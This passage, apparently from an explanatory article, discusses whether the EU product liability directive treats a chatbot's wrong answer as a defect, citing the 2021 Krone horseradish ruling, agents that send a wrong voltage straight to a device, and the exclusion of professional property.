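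It is less certain that a wrong answer makes a chatbot defective. The directive's preamble excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, from the definition of a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled under the previous directive that bad health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. The case was against the Austrian publisher Krone, whose newspaper had run a column telling readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice was injured.

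A provider could argue that a wrong voltage in a chatbot's answer is the same kind of information. An injured user could reply that the newspaper only printed a columnist's mistake, while the chatbot's software produced the voltage itself, so the defect is in how the product works. The user's argument seems stronger when an agent sends the voltage straight to a device, because no one reads it before the damage occurs.

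The directive covers injury and damage to private property, so a hobbyist whose drone burned down a garden shed might have a claim. But it excludes property used only for professional purposes, so a European farmer who lost a commercial crop, as Wu did, would have to rely on other law.
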